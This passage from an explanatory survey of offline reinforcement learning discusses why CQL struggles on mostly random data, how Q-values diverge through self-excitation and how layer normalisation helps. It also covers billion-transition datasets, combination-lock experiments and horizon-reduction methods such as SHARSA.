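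Mixed datasets should therefore be difficult for CQL when most of the data are poor. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) mixed random and expert data for Walker2d and HalfCheetah and found that CQL's performance fell as the random share rose. This is consistent with too much pessimism, since a good policy differs more from the average behaviour in the data when more of the data are random. But a larger random share can also mean fewer expert examples, so the experiment does not isolate the penalty's effect.

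CQL can still do well on such mixtures. In Kumar and colleagues' own tests, it scored 91 on a mixture of random and expert Walker2d data, while no competing method scored above 3. The proportions of the mixture and the strength of the penalty evidently affect how well CQL performs.

### Predicting when values will diverge

The minimum of two networks overestimated by trillions, and neither poor coverage nor noise explains this by itself. *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, by Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023), attributes such growth to self-excitation, in which raising the estimate for a recorded action raises the target for that estimate even more. They measure this by the largest eigenvalue of the matrix described in the section on approximation errors, where a positive value indicates that errors will grow.

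Yue and colleagues found that in an ordinary two-layer network, changing the output at one input could change the output at a distant input by about 4.5 times as much. If the distant input supplied the next value, then with γ = 0.99 the target would rise by about 4.5 for each unit increase in the estimate at the first input.

This can easily happen offline. Far from the data, such a network behaves almost like a linear function, so its estimates can be largest at extreme actions. Yue and colleagues observed that when values diverged, policies moved to the edge of the allowed action range. The dataset then had no rewards to correct the estimates for those actions, and updates on the data continued in the same direction.

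The theory predicted both whether and when learning would fail. Across discount factors, runs with a positive eigenvalue ended with estimates above a million. For a two-layer network trained by plain gradient descent, the inverse of the error should fall linearly and reach zero at a definite step. Yue and colleagues fitted a line to steps 450 to 500 that predicted a collapse at step 605, and the network's values and parameters became undefined at that step. With the Adam optimiser and three layers, values grew roughly with the cube of the number of steps.

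These predictions apply once the policy and the way the network generalises have settled. The analysis leaves out slowly updated target networks, and the researchers do not yet know why training reaches this steady state.

Layer normalisation reduces the effect of updates on value estimates for distant inputs. Yue and colleagues tested it in a large maze with a four-legged robot, using a method that combines value learning with imitation of the recorded data. With weak imitation, performance rose and then dropped to zero as the values diverged. With imitation weighted twenty times as strongly, the values remained stable, but the agent never got out of the maze because the recorded behaviour was too poor. Weak imitation with layer normalisation gave stable values and good performance.

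They also deleted 99% of the transitions from nine robot datasets. Every method they tested, including CQL, then diverged and scored only about 50 to 150 points in total. Layer normalisation raised CQL's total from 50 to 300 points. Deleting transitions both increases statistical noise and worsens coverage, so the drop can't be attributed to either one alone. The recovery is easier to interpret because normalisation adds no data, so it must have worked by changing how the network learns from the remaining data. Normalisation made little difference on the full datasets.

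### A billion transitions

Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, asked whether enough data with good coverage would solve the problem. They generated up to a billion transitions, about a thousand times the usual amount, for each of four difficult simulated tasks. These were rearranging eight cubes with a robot arm, two button puzzles, and getting a humanoid robot across a giant maze. The researchers generated the data with scripts that produced varied behaviour, and removed goals that might require actions unlike those in the data. To check coverage, they showed that standard methods could solve versions with fewer objects using data from the same scripts.

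None of the four standard methods solved all the tasks, and all of them failed completely on the task with eight cubes. Performance often stopped improving well below 100%. Networks up to 35 times as large helped on some tasks, but not enough.

To test whether bootstrapping caused the errors, Park and colleagues built a combination lock, a chain of between 256 and 4,096 states. In each state, one of two actions leads forward and the other leads back to the start. Each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the end, and rewards are not discounted. The data covered the problem uniformly and outcomes were deterministic, so neither missing actions nor noisy outcomes could explain the errors.

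One experiment on a combination-lock task compared a DQN trained with ordinary one-step targets to one trained with targets that contained 64 actual rewards. The two had similar TD errors, but the one-step network's values were much further from Q*, especially in states far from the end of the lock, and its performance fell faster as the lock got longer. With 4,096 states, one-step learning has to pass information through about 4,100 successive estimates, compared with 64 for the longer targets.

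The structure of the lock makes these errors especially harmful. In state i, counting from the start, the correct action is worth i more than the wrong one, so the difference is only 1 in the first state, where the accumulated errors are largest.

This is strong evidence that errors accumulate over long horizons even with full coverage, but weaker evidence about overestimation, because Park and colleagues report the size of the value errors but not their sign. They also did not compare the lock with a version that evaluates a fixed policy, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the maximum from other approximation errors.

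### Shortening the horizon

Using multi-step targets in an otherwise identical method substantially improved performance on many of the four large tasks. Hierarchical imitation, which uses one policy to choose an intermediate goal and another to reach it, helped on other tasks. It learns no values, so its gains cannot come from more accurate value estimates. Long tasks are evidently also difficult because the mapping from situations to good actions is complicated.

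Park and colleagues combined both changes in a method called SHARSA. It proposes several intermediate goals that resemble the data and picks the one with the highest estimated value. It estimates the value of the recorded behaviour over many steps at a time, without taking a maximum in the target. SHARSA therefore resembles the one-step method of Brandfonbrener and colleagues, but chooses among goals instead of individual actions. SHARSA and a close variant were the only methods to make real progress on all four tasks, but they did not reach 100% on every task, and more data did not always improve their results.

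*Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that this approach is limited because learning only from fixed-length segments can make optimal and suboptimal policies indistinguishable, even with unlimited data and no randomness. For example, two routes may earn the same rewards for ten steps and differ only afterwards. A learner that considers only ten-step segments has no basis for choosing between them.

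A multi-step target avoids this loss if it ends with an estimate of the value of what follows. But, as with old transitions in a replay buffer, the target is too low if the recorded policy's later actions were poor, and a billion more examples of the same behaviour will not raise it. Park and colleagues acknowledge that multi-step methods assume nearly optimal behaviour within short segments. The 2026 paper describes its result as complementary to theirs, since shortening the horizon can help in practice but is not safe in every problem.
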